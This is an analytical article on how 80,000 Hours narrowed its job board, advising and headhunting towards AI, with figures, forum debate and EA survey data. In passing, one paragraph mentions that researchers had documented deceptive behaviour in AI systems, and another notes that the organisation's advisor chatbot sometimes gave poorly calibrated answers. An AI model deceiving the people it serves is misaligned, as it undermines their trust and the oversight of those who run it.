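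That list included 95 open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, counting only their jobs in AI safety, policy and security. Barnes says the board does not post jobs at these companies that advance their models' capabilities. Even so, listing safety jobs there is controversial. In a forum exchange that began before the refocus, Barnes reported having lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but still listed some of its roles because a person might do good in them. Other users answered that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement of the company despite the disclaimer. Barnes changed the wording, and the board's FAQ now states that 80,000 Hours endorses the role, not the organisation.

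### How the board orders roles

Staff can also favour some roles over others through the order in which they appear. In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours board let users sort by newest, by closing date, or by either of two scores that combine the staff's rating of a role with its age. Both scores have the form

1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since posting)ᵏ

The exponent k is 1.8 for "Recent Ranked" and 1.1 for "Ranked". A higher exponent makes a role fall down the page faster as it ages. Suppose, with invented ratings, that staff gave a 9 to a role posted ten working days ago and a 1 to a role posted three working days ago. "Recent Ranked" puts the newer, lower-rated role first, with a score of 277 against 158. Under "Ranked", the older, higher-rated role leads by 794 to 597.

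Raising the ratings of AI roles would therefore make them more prominent without removing other roles, though under the first option the effect would fade within days. 80,000 Hours says the team tried other ways of ranking jobs in late 2025 and found that the existing one performed best, but it does not say how performance was measured. The board missed its click target in the same quarter because the team had prioritised a new user portal. The portal recommends jobs to each user and tracks applications, so a shared ranking may matter less in future.

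### AI's share of the listings

The number of AI jobs on the board was rising before the refocus. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, with a record in January 2025. Multiplied by twelve, these averages come to about 15% of all vacancies in 2023 and 23% in 2024.

An outside analysis on the EA Forum allows a rough estimate of AI's share for the following year. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the AI safety and security roles that the board published between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. If the monthly averages above apply, about 600 of them date from 2023 and 1,260 from 2024. That leaves roughly 1,800 for the last 14 months, or about 125 a month. The organisation's 2025 review gives a round total of about 5,000 vacancies a year, so AI's share would be around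 30%.

The two sources may define an AI job differently, so the last figure could be off by several percentage points. It suggests that AI's share grew no faster after the refocus than before it, which fits a policy of highlighting AI roles while leaving most others in place. Employers' demand for staff may therefore explain the rise just as well as the refocus does. 80,000 Hours warns that the number of roles in a problem area does not indicate how important it thinks the area is.

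### The change of July 2026

Barnes announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would move further towards AI and stop posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

| Area | From March 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | More prominence for the best roles | Main focus |
| Biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism | Still relevant to AGI | No change |
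| Global health, animal welfare, climate change | Higher bar and less searching | Entry-level and junior roles only |

Barnes gave three reasons: transformative AI might well arrive within five years, it seemed relatively unlikely to go well by default, and a long plateau in AI progress now seemed very unlikely. New models in the previous months had improved faster than Barnes expected. Barnes concluded that experienced people would do significantly more good, on average, in jobs that deal with transformative AI, and called the situation "all-hands-on-deck".

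This argument differs from the one in the 2025 announcement. The board had kept other causes because they took up little staff time. In 2026 Barnes was concerned about users' time: an experienced manager who finds a job at a malaria charity through the board isn't available to an AI safety group. On this view, a listing that takes a minute to post can mean a large loss if it attracts somebody who would otherwise have worked on AI. If that person would never have considered AI, removing the listing only makes it harder for the charity to hire.

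The job board kept junior roles because of the skills they teach. Barnes thought that some charities in global health and animal welfare are unusually good places to learn to estimate probabilities and weigh expected results, and hoped that people would later use those skills on transformative AI. Barnes acknowledged that the employers value these roles for other reasons, but thought they would still rather have them listed.

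Barnes answered several objections. One was that work outside AI is more tractable, and Barnes replied that AI's greater urgency and importance outweigh this. Another was that different people suit different work. Barnes replied that all causes need operations, strategy and communications staff, so fit usually depends on the type of role and not on the cause. This answer is good for a finance manager but weaker for an epidemiologist or a specialist in farm animal welfare, and experienced people, the group the new rule affects, are more likely to have specialised.

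Barnes also accepted that the audience might shrink, but thought the risk was small. Since the refocus, about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other roles, and 4% on a balance of the two. These figures cover only people who were still using the board after it had begun to highlight AI jobs, not those who had already left, and they don't show how many of the 8% were looking for senior work.

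80,000 Hours says the number of roles outside AI did not fall dramatically, partly because it was slightly widening its criteria for early-career jobs, but it gives no counts. According to figures Barnes posted in a comment, 133 of the 287 biosecurity roles the board had published in 2025 by then (46%) had only mid-career or senior tags. If global health jobs had a similar mix, the rule would exclude nearly half of them.

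The experience tags are imperfect too. A forum user who had looked for work in biosecurity replied that many "junior" roles also accept senior candidates or require a master's degree or a doctorate. A global health job tagged "junior" could stay on the board and still go to an experienced person.

### Three boards or one

In March 2025 a forum user, Manuel Allgaier, asked whether there was room for a board that covered all causes. Barnes replied that it was possible, but that three existing boards already divided the work between them. 80,000 Hours focused on existential risk, Probably Good leaned towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. Barnes thought the effort of building a combined board might do more good elsewhere.

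The other two boards were already strong in their own areas. Probably Good (2024) launched its board on the forum in May 2024 and had more global health jobs than 80,000 Hours in its first week. It also planned to expand in climate change, which Barnes's three-way division leaves out. A commenter in the same thread counted about 83 positions on Animal Advocacy Careers' board and 51 animal welfare jobs on 80,000 Hours' board. A jobseeker who relied on 80,000 Hours alone therefore missed many roles even before the refocus.

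The boards reach different people, however. Probably Good said that most of its audience had never heard of 80,000 Hours or Animal Advocacy Careers. An employer that wants applicants who already know effective altruism may find fewer of them on Probably Good's board.

Allgaier suggested that somebody could automatically collect the listings from all three boards, though this would be worthwhile only if a busy website linked to the result. The *Opportunities board* on Effective Altruism's main website, which lists courses, volunteering and events as well as jobs, already does part of this. In April 2026 it had 163 entries for AI safety and policy, 101 for global health and development, 48 for animal welfare and 19 for climate change. Barnes recommended it in July 2026 along with the boards run by Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and 80,000 Hours began to link to all three more prominently.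 It was not yet clear whether experienced jobseekers would follow the links.

### Placements and the employer survey

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through the board in 2024, about one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high, because reports arrive late and many placements go unreported. The upper limit would be about 426 placements, or one for every 2,300 clicks. These totals include fellowships, contract work, volunteering and scholarships, so not every placement is a career change.

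Around the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about how useful the board was for finding candidates. It learned of about 181 new placements. The survey's other results were mixed:

- Forty-five organisations gave answers it could use, and at these about 20.8% of top candidates had applied through the board.
- The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024.
- The board was sending more weak applicants than in 2024.

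The 181 placements aren't directly comparable with the 142 for 2024, because "new" may mean new to 80,000 Hours, and some people may have started earlier. The 20.8% comes from about half of the organisations, and employers that had hired through the board may have been more willing to answer. If the other 46 organisations had found none of their top candidates through the board, and all the organisations had similar numbers of top candidates, the share would fall to about 10%.

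Even complete answers would not show how much difference the board made. An employer may know that an applicant came from the board, but not whether that person would soon have seen the vacancy elsewhere, what they would have done otherwise, or how good the next candidate would have been. MacAskill's early work on replaceability raised this last problem. If the runner-up would have done 90% as much good in the job, the placement adds only a tenth of the job's value, adjusted for what each of them would do without the job. For headhunting, 80,000 Hours counts placements in which it thinks its search made some difference, which is a stricter test than tracing a hire to the board.

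The board's effect also depends on how many people employers can take on. Barnes told a frustrated jobseeker that applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a role needs, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people. Where the number of posts is fixed, the board can help employers hire better candidates, but it doesn't increase the number of people working on the problem, and each extra weak application takes up the employer's time.

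## Advising and headhunting

Anyone can browse the job board, but 80,000 Hours has to choose which applicants to advise because each adviser can speak to only a few hundred people a year. Since the refocus, it has given more weight to applicants' interest in AI. Headhunting is narrower still, because staff search for candidates only on behalf of employers in AI safety and governance, including for some biosecurity and support roles that contribute to that work.

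### From application to introductions

Applicants for a call fill in a form that takes about ten minutes. Its two substantive questions are which problems they think are most pressing and which careers they are considering. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system makes the first assessment, using criteria that staff developed from over 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. Staff then look at many of the applications themselves. Where 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the system's decision would match its staff's, that decision can stand without human review, though applicants can ask for a second look. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* described the same arrangement but also included the sentence "We read every application individually".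 The organisation had removed that sentence by September 2026.

Successful applicants choose an adviser, book a video call and send some further information. Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising* summarised how this worked in December 2019, based on an interview with Michelle Hutchinson, who later directed the team. A preparation document asked people what they were naturally good at and what they were most unsure about. In the call, Hutchinson usually tried to produce a ranked list of options, with a next step for testing each of the top two or three, such as reading about a field and then talking to somebody who worked in it. She found introductions were sometimes the most useful part, and expected most of the value to come from small changes to people's plans.

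Because advisers make introductions and pass names to employers, people may be reluctant to disagree with them. A forum user raised this worry in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question-and-answer thread that the adviser Abigail Hoskin led in September 2023. A former manager of the advisers replied that the team recorded most calls, with permission, and that colleagues often reviewed them. The manager thought advisers could usually tell when people were saying what they thought the adviser wanted to hear. The refocus probably makes that harder to detect, because applicants who know that AI gets priority have a reason to exaggerate their interest in it, and one of the two main questions on the form gives them the opportunity.

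### Applicants interested in other causes

The advisers already favoured AI before 2025. In the 2023 thread, one adviser wrote that they were more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it, partly because they could help most in the fields they knew best. A user who had heard that advisers "just tell everyone to go into AI safety" asked for percentages to refute it, but the team did not have any. The adviser who answered said that they discussed the top causes but deferred to people's own preferences, and that some colleagues had considered AI safety and found it was not for them.

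Without those percentages, nobody can measure how much the refocus changed the mix of calls. 80,000 Hours' May 2026 advert for advisers, *Open position*, described the calls as "largely AI safety", with a smaller proportion on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

Applicants interested mainly in another cause, such as animal welfare, get a mixed message. 80,000 Hours says it is most helpful to people who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress and hope to work on one of its pressing problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". But it encourages people who are unsure which problem to choose to apply anyway, and it lists the Good Food Institute and GiveWell among the places where people it has advised now work. When it turns applicants down, it often suggests someone else to talk to or sends resources, and it invites them to reapply if their situation changes. The advising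 page does not mention Probably Good or Animal Advocacy Careers, the two services that 80,000 Hours recommended for other causes in its announcement.

Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, was more direct in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80K advising*, a forum thread that a university organiser started after the refocus. Porteous wrote that the team still planned to talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to applicants not primarily interested in AI. Porteous recommended applying unless a rejection would be too discouraging, because answering the two questions is useful in itself. Someone who reads only the advising page could miss that being mainly interested in another cause lowers their chance of getting a call.

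80,000 Hours also began offering calls directly to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, rather than relying entirely on people to come forward. By May 2026 it was considering advising aimed at potential founders of new organisations, more calls with senior people, and small grants to help people make a career move.

### Ten times the applications

Most of the growth in competition for calls came before the refocus, as figures from 80,000 Hours show:

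| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls as a share of applications (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31% |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38% |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25% |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19% |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14% |

Applications grew more than tenfold in four years, while calls grew less than fivefold. Advisers' limited time explains much of the difference. One adviser estimated in 2023 that each person advised took 2.25 hours, including preparation, notes, introductions and follow-up emails. At about 400 calls a year, that comes to 900 hours, and advisers also have to keep up with the fields they advise on.

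The last column is the ratio of calls to applications, not an acceptance rate. 80,000 Hours said in *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) that it had spoken to about half of the people who applied in 2021, but the ratio for that year was 38%. A year's ratio is lower when people apply twice, apply in December and have their call in January, or never book a call after being accepted. Second calls and calls that advisers offer directly raise it. The fall from 31% to 14% still suggests that getting a call became much harder.

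In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that raising the bar for applications had cut calls by about 20%. The refocus was probably not the only reason, because 80,000 Hours also blamed a shortage of advisers. It also said that it delivered around 1,400 calls a year and expected to maintain that in 2025. Both statements can be true if calls from direct approaches made up for the loss, or if the 20% cut was from a level above 1,400.

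Later figures suggest a lower total. At the start of 2026, 80,000 Hours had four advisers and aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter. At that rate, they would hold about 1,200 calls a year, 9% fewer than in 2024 and 20% fewer than in 2023. 80,000 Hours wanted to hire up to three more advisers that May and expected each to hold 10 to 12 calls a week. If three new advisers each held ten calls a week for 44 weeks a year, they would add 1,320 calls and more than double the annual total.

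The average rating of the calls was 5.91 out of 7 in 2020 and 6.03 in 2024, so the ratings don't suggest that the calls became less useful as competition grew. 80,000 Hours also says that 76% of the people it has advised changed their plans to something with more impact. It published the same percentage in November 2025 and September 2026, so the figure is weak evidence about advice given since the refocus.

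### Advice without an application

By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had turned AdvisorBot, its chatbot for people preparing for calls, into an "AI advisor" that anyone could use without applying. It ran on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, according to a forum post that month, *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026). The advisor can search the job board, remember what a user has told it and send emails about deadlines.

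People interested in other causes can reach the chatbot more easily than a human adviser. In JP Addison's experience, it will help users find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one, but will raise AI safety if they ask which cause to put first. One person who had been disappointed not to get a call welcomed the chatbot as a way to get 80,000 Hours' approach to career advice.

Users rated the chatbot 6.0 out of 7 on average across 911 responses. This isn't comparable with the almost identical rating for human calls in 2024, because the chatbot asks for a rating only after its fourth message, which leaves out people who gave up sooner, and it asks how users are finding the experience rather than whether it changed their plans. The developers test whether the chatbot avoids empty encouragement when a user correctly suspects that a job is out of reach. Addison had still seen it give poorly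 calibrated answers, and advised people to discuss its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

### Why headhunting came back

80,000 Hours paused headhunting from 2021 to 2023 partly because of cost-effectiveness and partly because it thought it was running too many programmes for a team of its size. It said it started again because staff knew more potential candidates, transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, and there were more important jobs to fill, especially in AI safety, policy and security.

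The third reason depends on how long each programme takes to produce results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that career advice leads someone to take a degree and start useful work in four years, while a headhunter can place an equally able person in three months. Count only the work each does before AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives in | Useful years after the degree | Useful years after the search | Search ÷ degree |
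|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 20 years | 16 | 19.75 | 1.2 |

If advanced AI will arrive soon, a small advantage of headhunting becomes a large one. In 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its forecast somewhat later, which weakened this reason, but the other two reasons did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive.

The comparison favours headhunting less than it seems to, because headhunters can only place people who already have the skills, and slower programmes help people gain those skills. Advising can also get results quickly. Hutchinson once spoke to someone who planned to stay at a technology company for another couple of years, and suggested applying to DeepMind immediately. The person applied and got a job there.

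### How a search works

In the version of the headhunting service that 80,000 Hours launched in late April 2025, a hiring manager filled in a form describing the person they wanted. A system built on large language models produced a list of candidates, a staff member checked it, and the manager received it within one or two working days. 80,000 Hours did not try to persuade candidates to take the job, nor did it help the employer assess them.

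Staff time per search fell from hours to as little as five minutes. At that rate, 100 searches would take about eight hours instead of 200 to 500. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous quarterly record of 47. It then said its main constraint was the number of important vacancies. It was much less sure whether the automated lists were as good as those made by people, and continued to sort candidates by hand for some searches.

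In late 2025, the team shifted its effort to AI-assisted human searches, expecting the lessons to improve the automated tool too. According to De Santis, in the summer of 2026 AI drew up the first list from a database of over 16,000 candidates and a human headhunter refined it.

The number of searches continued to grow after the change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a job advert from summer 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in the second quarter of that year, 51% more than in the first. Employers contacted candidates more than 2,000 times, 2.7 times the previous quarter's figure, so contacts per search rose by about 80% (2.7 ÷ 1.51 ≈ 1.8). Better lists could explain this rise, but the mix of vacancies may also have changed, and the extra contacts may not have led to more hires.

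### How many hires it causes

Between the restart in 2023 and the September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about five per 100 searches. More than half of the searches were from 2025, and some employers would not yet have finished hiring, so the final rate may be higher.

80,000 Hours judges that a search made a difference if the employer was not otherwise considering the person and the person had not applied by another route. It counted 15 such cases in 2025 by the time of the review, and described them as jobs that probably would not have been filled otherwise. That claim is too strong, because the test shows only that this candidate probably would not have got the job without the search. The employer might have hired the runner-up, which is the replaceability problem again. 80,000 Hours acknowledges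 that it is hard to establish what would have happened without a search.

The service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. The team ran at least 575 searches in that time, counting only the periods for which it has given figures, so the rate was still unlikely to be much above seven placements per 100 searches. The newer total may also include people the employer would have found anyway.

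80,000 Hours estimates that the list it sends an employer has a one-in-six chance of including the person eventually hired. About half of the people hired were never in its database, rising to nearly two-thirds for the most important searches. The organisation considers the database its biggest constraint, but by these figures its searches also miss many people who are already in it. If half of the hires were in the database and a sixth reached the list, the searches found only a third of those they could have found. Adding everyone who was missing would double the success rate with searches as good as they are now, while perfect searches of the existing database would triple it.

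80,000 Hours says it often misses people because it knows too little about their experience and interests. Users of the AI advisor can now choose to let the headhunters see what they tell it, which gives the team more information than a CV does. In its advert for a database lead, 80,000 Hours asked the new hire to set rules covering where information comes from, what permission the team has to use it and what each candidate would expect.

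## Reactions from people working on other causes

The two comments with the most votes under Bowerman's announcement both expressed regret, although neither commenter opposed work on AI. In one, Rockwell found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the organisation as it had been. Rockwell argued that if transformative AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work at once, whether or not they believed the forecast, and that the world would still need people to reduce suffering in the time left. In reply, Cody Fenwick agreed with both points and said that 80,000 Hours was only deciding where its own next efforts would do the most good.

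### Backing a single cause

The other comment came from Zach Groff, who posts as zdgroff and works on AI. He found strong longtermism mostly persuasive and agreed that AI was probably the most pressing problem. But he thought a central organisation should not commit entirely to one cause when so much was uncertain.

Part of the uncertainty is moral. Groff thought that putting existential risk first required longtermism, and perhaps fanaticism, so he wanted to give some weight to causes that require neither. He also wanted to rely partly on rules of thumb, and pointed out that 80,000 Hours had said factory farming might be humanity's greatest current moral mistake. The rest is about facts. AGI seemed closer than before, but an earlier date does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely. Groff also saw both progress and setbacks, and signs that AI might improve more gradually as it approached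 and passed human level.

Koehler accepted that AI was not certainly or obviously the top problem. Koehler saw the refocus as continuing an old pattern, in which 80,000 Hours put more weight on existential risk than the rest of effective altruism did, while the movement as a whole kept supporting other work. Koehler's best guess was that this wider support was good, but that was not totally certain, because the movement might also do a lot of good if all of it turned to AI.

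On that view, the movement can spread its risk across causes even if each organisation focuses on one. But this requires other organisations with enough reach to cover the remaining causes. Nick Laing, a commenter who works on one of them, called the existing alternatives "minnows" next to 80,000 Hours. Koehler also conceded, in a reply to Mjreard, that it is hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing a chosen goal with enough focus to be effective.

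### Whether the ranking needs longtermism

Robi Rahman disputed Groff's claim about longtermism by citing an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander recommends telling people that they and everyone they know might die, because this makes the problem compelling without any controversial philosophy. Groff replied that the essay was about how to persuade people, whereas he was asking how an impartial person should compare causes. He agreed that even without longtermism, reducing existential risk could do more good than ordinary public spending. But he said it was much harder to do more good than the best work on global health or factory farming, a point Michael Dickens also made.

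Greg Colbourn replied with a guess that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars for each year it gained, or about $1 per year of healthy life. The arithmetic works if AGI would otherwise certainly kill everyone and the campaign would certainly succeed, since $4 billion divided among 8 billion people is $0.50 each. If each of those conditions had only a 10% chance of being true, to use invented figures, the expected cost would rise a hundredfold to $50 per year of life. That equals the career guide's figure of about $3,000 to save a child's life, if the child lives for another 60 years.

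With those figures, the two causes do equal good per dollar, without counting anyone not yet born. If either chance is only 1%, global health does ten times as much good per dollar. If both are 30%, the campaign does nine times as much. So Koehler's claim that the risks are high enough to make fanaticism unnecessary could be right for a reader who gives AI a high chance of causing extinction and thinks people can prevent it. A more sceptical reader would need to value future generations to rank the causes the same way. The calculation also leaves out animals, and the case for work on factory farming may be stronger than the one for global health.

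Colbourn later added that wanting to avoid being killed by AI is neither longtermist nor fanatical, and doesn't have to be altruistic. Another commenter agreed, but said the question was whether extra effort does more good on AI risk than on animal welfare or global health.

People in the movement disagree about the values involved. In *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024), 46% of respondents in 2022 agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and 37% disagreed. Two-thirds were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of a high impact, but only 37% endorsed being roughly neutral about risk if that made them more likely to achieve nothing, and 41% did not. Agreement with these three ideas, and with a fourth about the importance of digital minds, explained about 30% of the variation in how far people favoured longtermist causes, which leaves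 room for disagreements about facts.

### Animals in a world with AGI

Some people who prioritize animal welfare doubted that the new goal was good for animals. A commenter, CB, said that most of the individuals AGI will affect are animals, and asked whether 80,000 Hours had considered this. Binksmith, 80,000 Hours' chief of staff, replied that the organization's definition of impact included non-human sentient beings and would continue to.

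Maxtandy made the more radical objection that work to keep humans in control of AI might make things worse. If people keep control of superintelligent AI and still want meat, they might farm hundreds of trillions of animals. Maxtandy thought that civilisation probably does more harm than good once farmed animals are counted, so a future in which it survives and expands unchanged could be worse than extinction.

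Fenwick replied that this was one reason 80,000 Hours spoke of making AGI "go well". The phrase covers the danger of harmful values becoming permanent as well as that of extinction. The organisation had also written about futures that are terrible even though people control AI. Fenwick had no settled view on whether anyone could do much about such futures, but thought it worth finding out.

Maxtandy also suggested that moral progress before AGI arrives might help, because AI systems could copy the values of the society that builds them. Fenwick was sceptical. He thought that even halving malaria deaths in a year would not make AGI meaningfully more likely to have good values, and that the reason to do so was that people's lives matter.

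That answer works well for malaria but less well for animal welfare, where the purpose of the work is often to change people's values. The May 2026 strategy page doesn't resolve the issue. It lists the wellbeing of all beings among the organisation's values, but none of the three risks it names is specifically about animals.

### A way into effective altruism

People in community building worried most about the effect on newcomers. Håkon Harnes suggested that many people enter the movement through more intuitive causes, such as global health, and only later take an interest in AI. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good.

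The survey's detailed results confirm the first figure, with 59.2% of respondents naming 80,000 Hours as an influence. Respondents could choose several influences, and personal contact with people in the movement came second at 45%. Some respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which inflates its share, but it still came first without them, at 53.2%. Far fewer respondents, 15.8%, had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. Among the most recent joiners the figure was 24.6%, so its importance as a first contact was growing just before the refocus.

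Groff also cited a survey finding that about 30% of people in the movement would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause. The figure matches one that Jamie E and Moss report from a survey of about 600 people, conducted from December 2023 to January 2024. The survey asked respondents whether they would have got involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of the respondents, 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have, and 57.2% thought they at least probably would have.

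Groff slightly overstates this, because those respondents gave a probability. They were also asked to imagine the whole movement neglecting a cause, a much larger change than one organisation narrowing its work. A majority said the movement's ideas had influenced them more than its specific causes had.

Combining the surveys suggests that roughly 5% of members first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours and would probably have stayed away without their cause (15.8% × 31.5%). This assumes the 31.5% applies equally to people who came by every route. Counting everyone who named 80,000 Hours as important raises the estimate to about 19%. Both figures probably overstate the loss, since some of these people came for AI and others would have found another way in. But they also miss people who would have liked the movement's ideas and now never encounter them.

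Another of Groff's claims, that existential risk is not most members' top cause, depends on how one counts ties. In the 2022 survey, 63.6% gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause, but only 37.6% did so without rating another kind of cause equally high. Among less engaged respondents, 31% gave their highest rating only to near-term causes such as global poverty, and 26% only to longtermist ones. Among highly engaged respondents, the figures were 13% and 47%. A website that leads with AI may therefore suit committed members better than the newcomers it is trying to attract.

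Bowerman replied to Laing that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into effective altruism. Laing answered that it played an enormous role in bringing people in, whatever its aim. Both are right, and the survey supports Laing's claim about that role. An organisation may decide that a change is worthwhile even if it loses this side effect, but other groups still get fewer recruits.

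Messinger was the most direct about the loss of newcomers, writing "I think this is definitely a hit," but judged the refocus worth it overall. Messinger also thought the loss might be smaller than critics feared, because AI had become part of everyday life, researchers had begun to document deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and a general guide to doing good that barely discussed AI might soon seem out of touch.

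In a comment on 4 April 2025, Bowerman wrote that the 80,000 Hours website would keep sending new visitors to the career guide, which would still be mainly about principles but might bring up AI sooner. People who arrived with an interest in AI might get a separate route through the site.

### University groups

Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said the group asked participants to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory course. It presented 80,000 Hours as a good source of advice on every kind of career in the movement. The organisers had begun to feel uncomfortable doing this before the announcement, because they knew how much the advisers favoured AI. Birnbaum now expected them to stop referring newcomers to 80,000 Hours and look for another service.

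A former Chicago organiser, henryj, said the prospect of a personal call motivated students, even though many applicants didn't get one, and that the application made them think through their plans. Henryj thought groups would lose these benefits as well as the advice, and that new members who had not yet chosen a cause would need help from somewhere else. An organiser elsewhere, akash, described one solution, a course in which each participant talked with a mentor twice and filled in a planning sheet adapted from 80,000 Hours before the second conversation. Akash still thought groups could use the career guide, which a professor with no connection to the movement had assigned to a class.

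Laing said that sending a student to 80,000 Hours would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch", since its advice could lead in only one direction. Neel Nanda thought the announcement was an improvement. He argued that if the organisation had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was far better to say so than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

Birnbaum's account supports Nanda's view, because it shows that the mismatch existed before the announcement. But the announcement helps only students who know about it, and those referred by a general introductory course may not. Binksmith suggested that organisers offer a choice of careers services and explain what 80,000 Hours might overlook, which would solve most of the problem.

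A commenter called Jason added that an adviser can hold strong views without pressing them on anyone, as most therapists do. An adviser who is honest about their conclusions therefore still has to decide how far to steer the person asking. Jason accepted that 80,000 Hours had never been that neutral, since it existed to benefit the world and not its clients, but thought the refocus moved it further from making decisions jointly with clients.

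Another commenter, huw, raised the effect on young people's mental health. He thought he might be reasonably good at AI safety work but had avoided it partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". Koehler replied that 80,000 Hours had published nothing on this particular issue, and that the issue was one reason not to recommend AI work to everyone.

### Tone, notice and consultation

Laing found the announcement upbeat and "tone deaf", with almost no recognition that it might hurt people who had given their careers to global health or animal welfare. He also thought it left out the most serious downsides. In it, 80,000 Hours accepted that other causes would become more neglected, but did not discuss the narrower route into the movement, its own influence on the movement's priorities, or the members who would feel left behind. Manuel Allgaier, however, found the tone clear and sober, and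 thought the organisation should do whatever had the most impact, even if the community would have preferred something else.

Bowerman apologised the next day. He wrote that he had come to effective altruism through global health himself and wished he had done more to soften the blow. He would have liked the post to convey more of the mood of a comment by Conor Barnes, who was glad of the decision but hated living in a world that made it necessary. Koehler had reviewed the post before publication, mainly for clarity and brevity, and regretted not doing more to show that staff had thought about the downsides.

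In these replies, Bowerman conceded most of what Laing had said about presentation, and Laing thanked him. He conceded less about the decision itself because he still considered its costs less stark than Laing did. Bowerman began his comment of 4 April by calling the amount of preventable suffering in the world "an unspeakable travesty" and describing the organisation's priorities as triage.

In a later forum post, *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated accepted that the change might be right but complained that there had been no public consultation or warning. The writer was about to start university and had used 80,000 Hours to introduce people to effective altruism. Its coaching had also been pivotal in the writer's move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity. BiologyTranslated thought they would probably never have joined the movement if 80,000 Hours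 had covered only AI at the time.

One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours was only saying openly what had long been true, since the movement's most influential people and institutions had favoured AI for years. That commenter preferred blunt honesty, and BiologyTranslated partly came to agree. Another commenter disagreed with the refocus but doubted that a warning in December of a change in March would have done much beyond reducing the shock. They also thought that consulting the community would take a lot of resources, and that the independence of the community's organisations was a strength.

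BiologyTranslated answered that advance notice would have given other careers services time to prepare and let course organisers find replacements for material that 80,000 Hours might move or stop updating. The writer wanted organisations to announce major changes a set time in advance, even if they had no intention of altering their plans.

The case for advance notice is stronger than the case for consultation. 80,000 Hours would have lost little by giving a few weeks' warning to groups that relied on its services, even if it believed AGI might arrive in five years. The comment of 4 April contained much of the practical detail those groups needed, but it came two weeks after the announcement.

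People also differed on who was entitled to a say in the decision. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought the views of 80,000 Hours' staff were not the only relevant ones, because the organisation had so much influence over the movement. Jason thought stronger duties applied to shared infrastructure that is close to a natural monopoly, such as the forum or a university group. He didn't think careers advice was in that category, because others could offer it, though he too would have liked more notice.

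### The Centre for Effective Altruism's response

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement through conferences, local groups and the forum, replied within a day. Oscar Howie, chief of staff to its head, Zachary Robinson, wrote that CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach. Under this approach, CEA promotes the question of how best to help others and ways of thinking about it, without recommending a single answer. Howie quoted Robinson's earlier statement that effective altruism is not AI safety, longtermism or effective giving.

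Howie presented the decision as an application of the same principles, since 80,000 Hours had changed its plans in response to new evidence, and he agreed that reducing the risks of AI was critically important. He was sad that its staff would do less for the movement directly and said CEA would help fill the gaps. A week later, CEA published a strategy for building the movement's momentum.

CEA could preserve a broad introduction to effective altruism, but a student who finished it would still have to go elsewhere for a careers adviser. When Ula Zarosa asked whether CEA could quickly set up careers advice covering every cause, Robinson replied that he wanted such a service to exist but that CEA lacked the staff and had other priorities.

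### Newcomers since the refocus

The surveys of 2022 to 2024 predate the refocus, so they cannot show its effects, but they provide a baseline. A reader commenting on Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* asked why there had been no survey in 2025. A new survey could ask people who joined after March 2025 where they first heard of effective altruism and which cause interested them at the time. If the share naming 80,000 Hours fell well below 24.6%, and fewer of them came for global health or animals, the critics' prediction would look right.

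The organisation's own figures are weak evidence of how the decision affected recruitment to effective altruism or interest in other causes. Engagement hours grew in 2025 mainly because of videos, and people who watch a video about AI may never hear of effective altruism, so engagement could have grown while fewer people joined the movement. The drop in website visits is hard to interpret because the organisation also cut its marketing. The high share of job board clicks on AI roles could mean that people interested in other causes have changed their minds, or that they have left.

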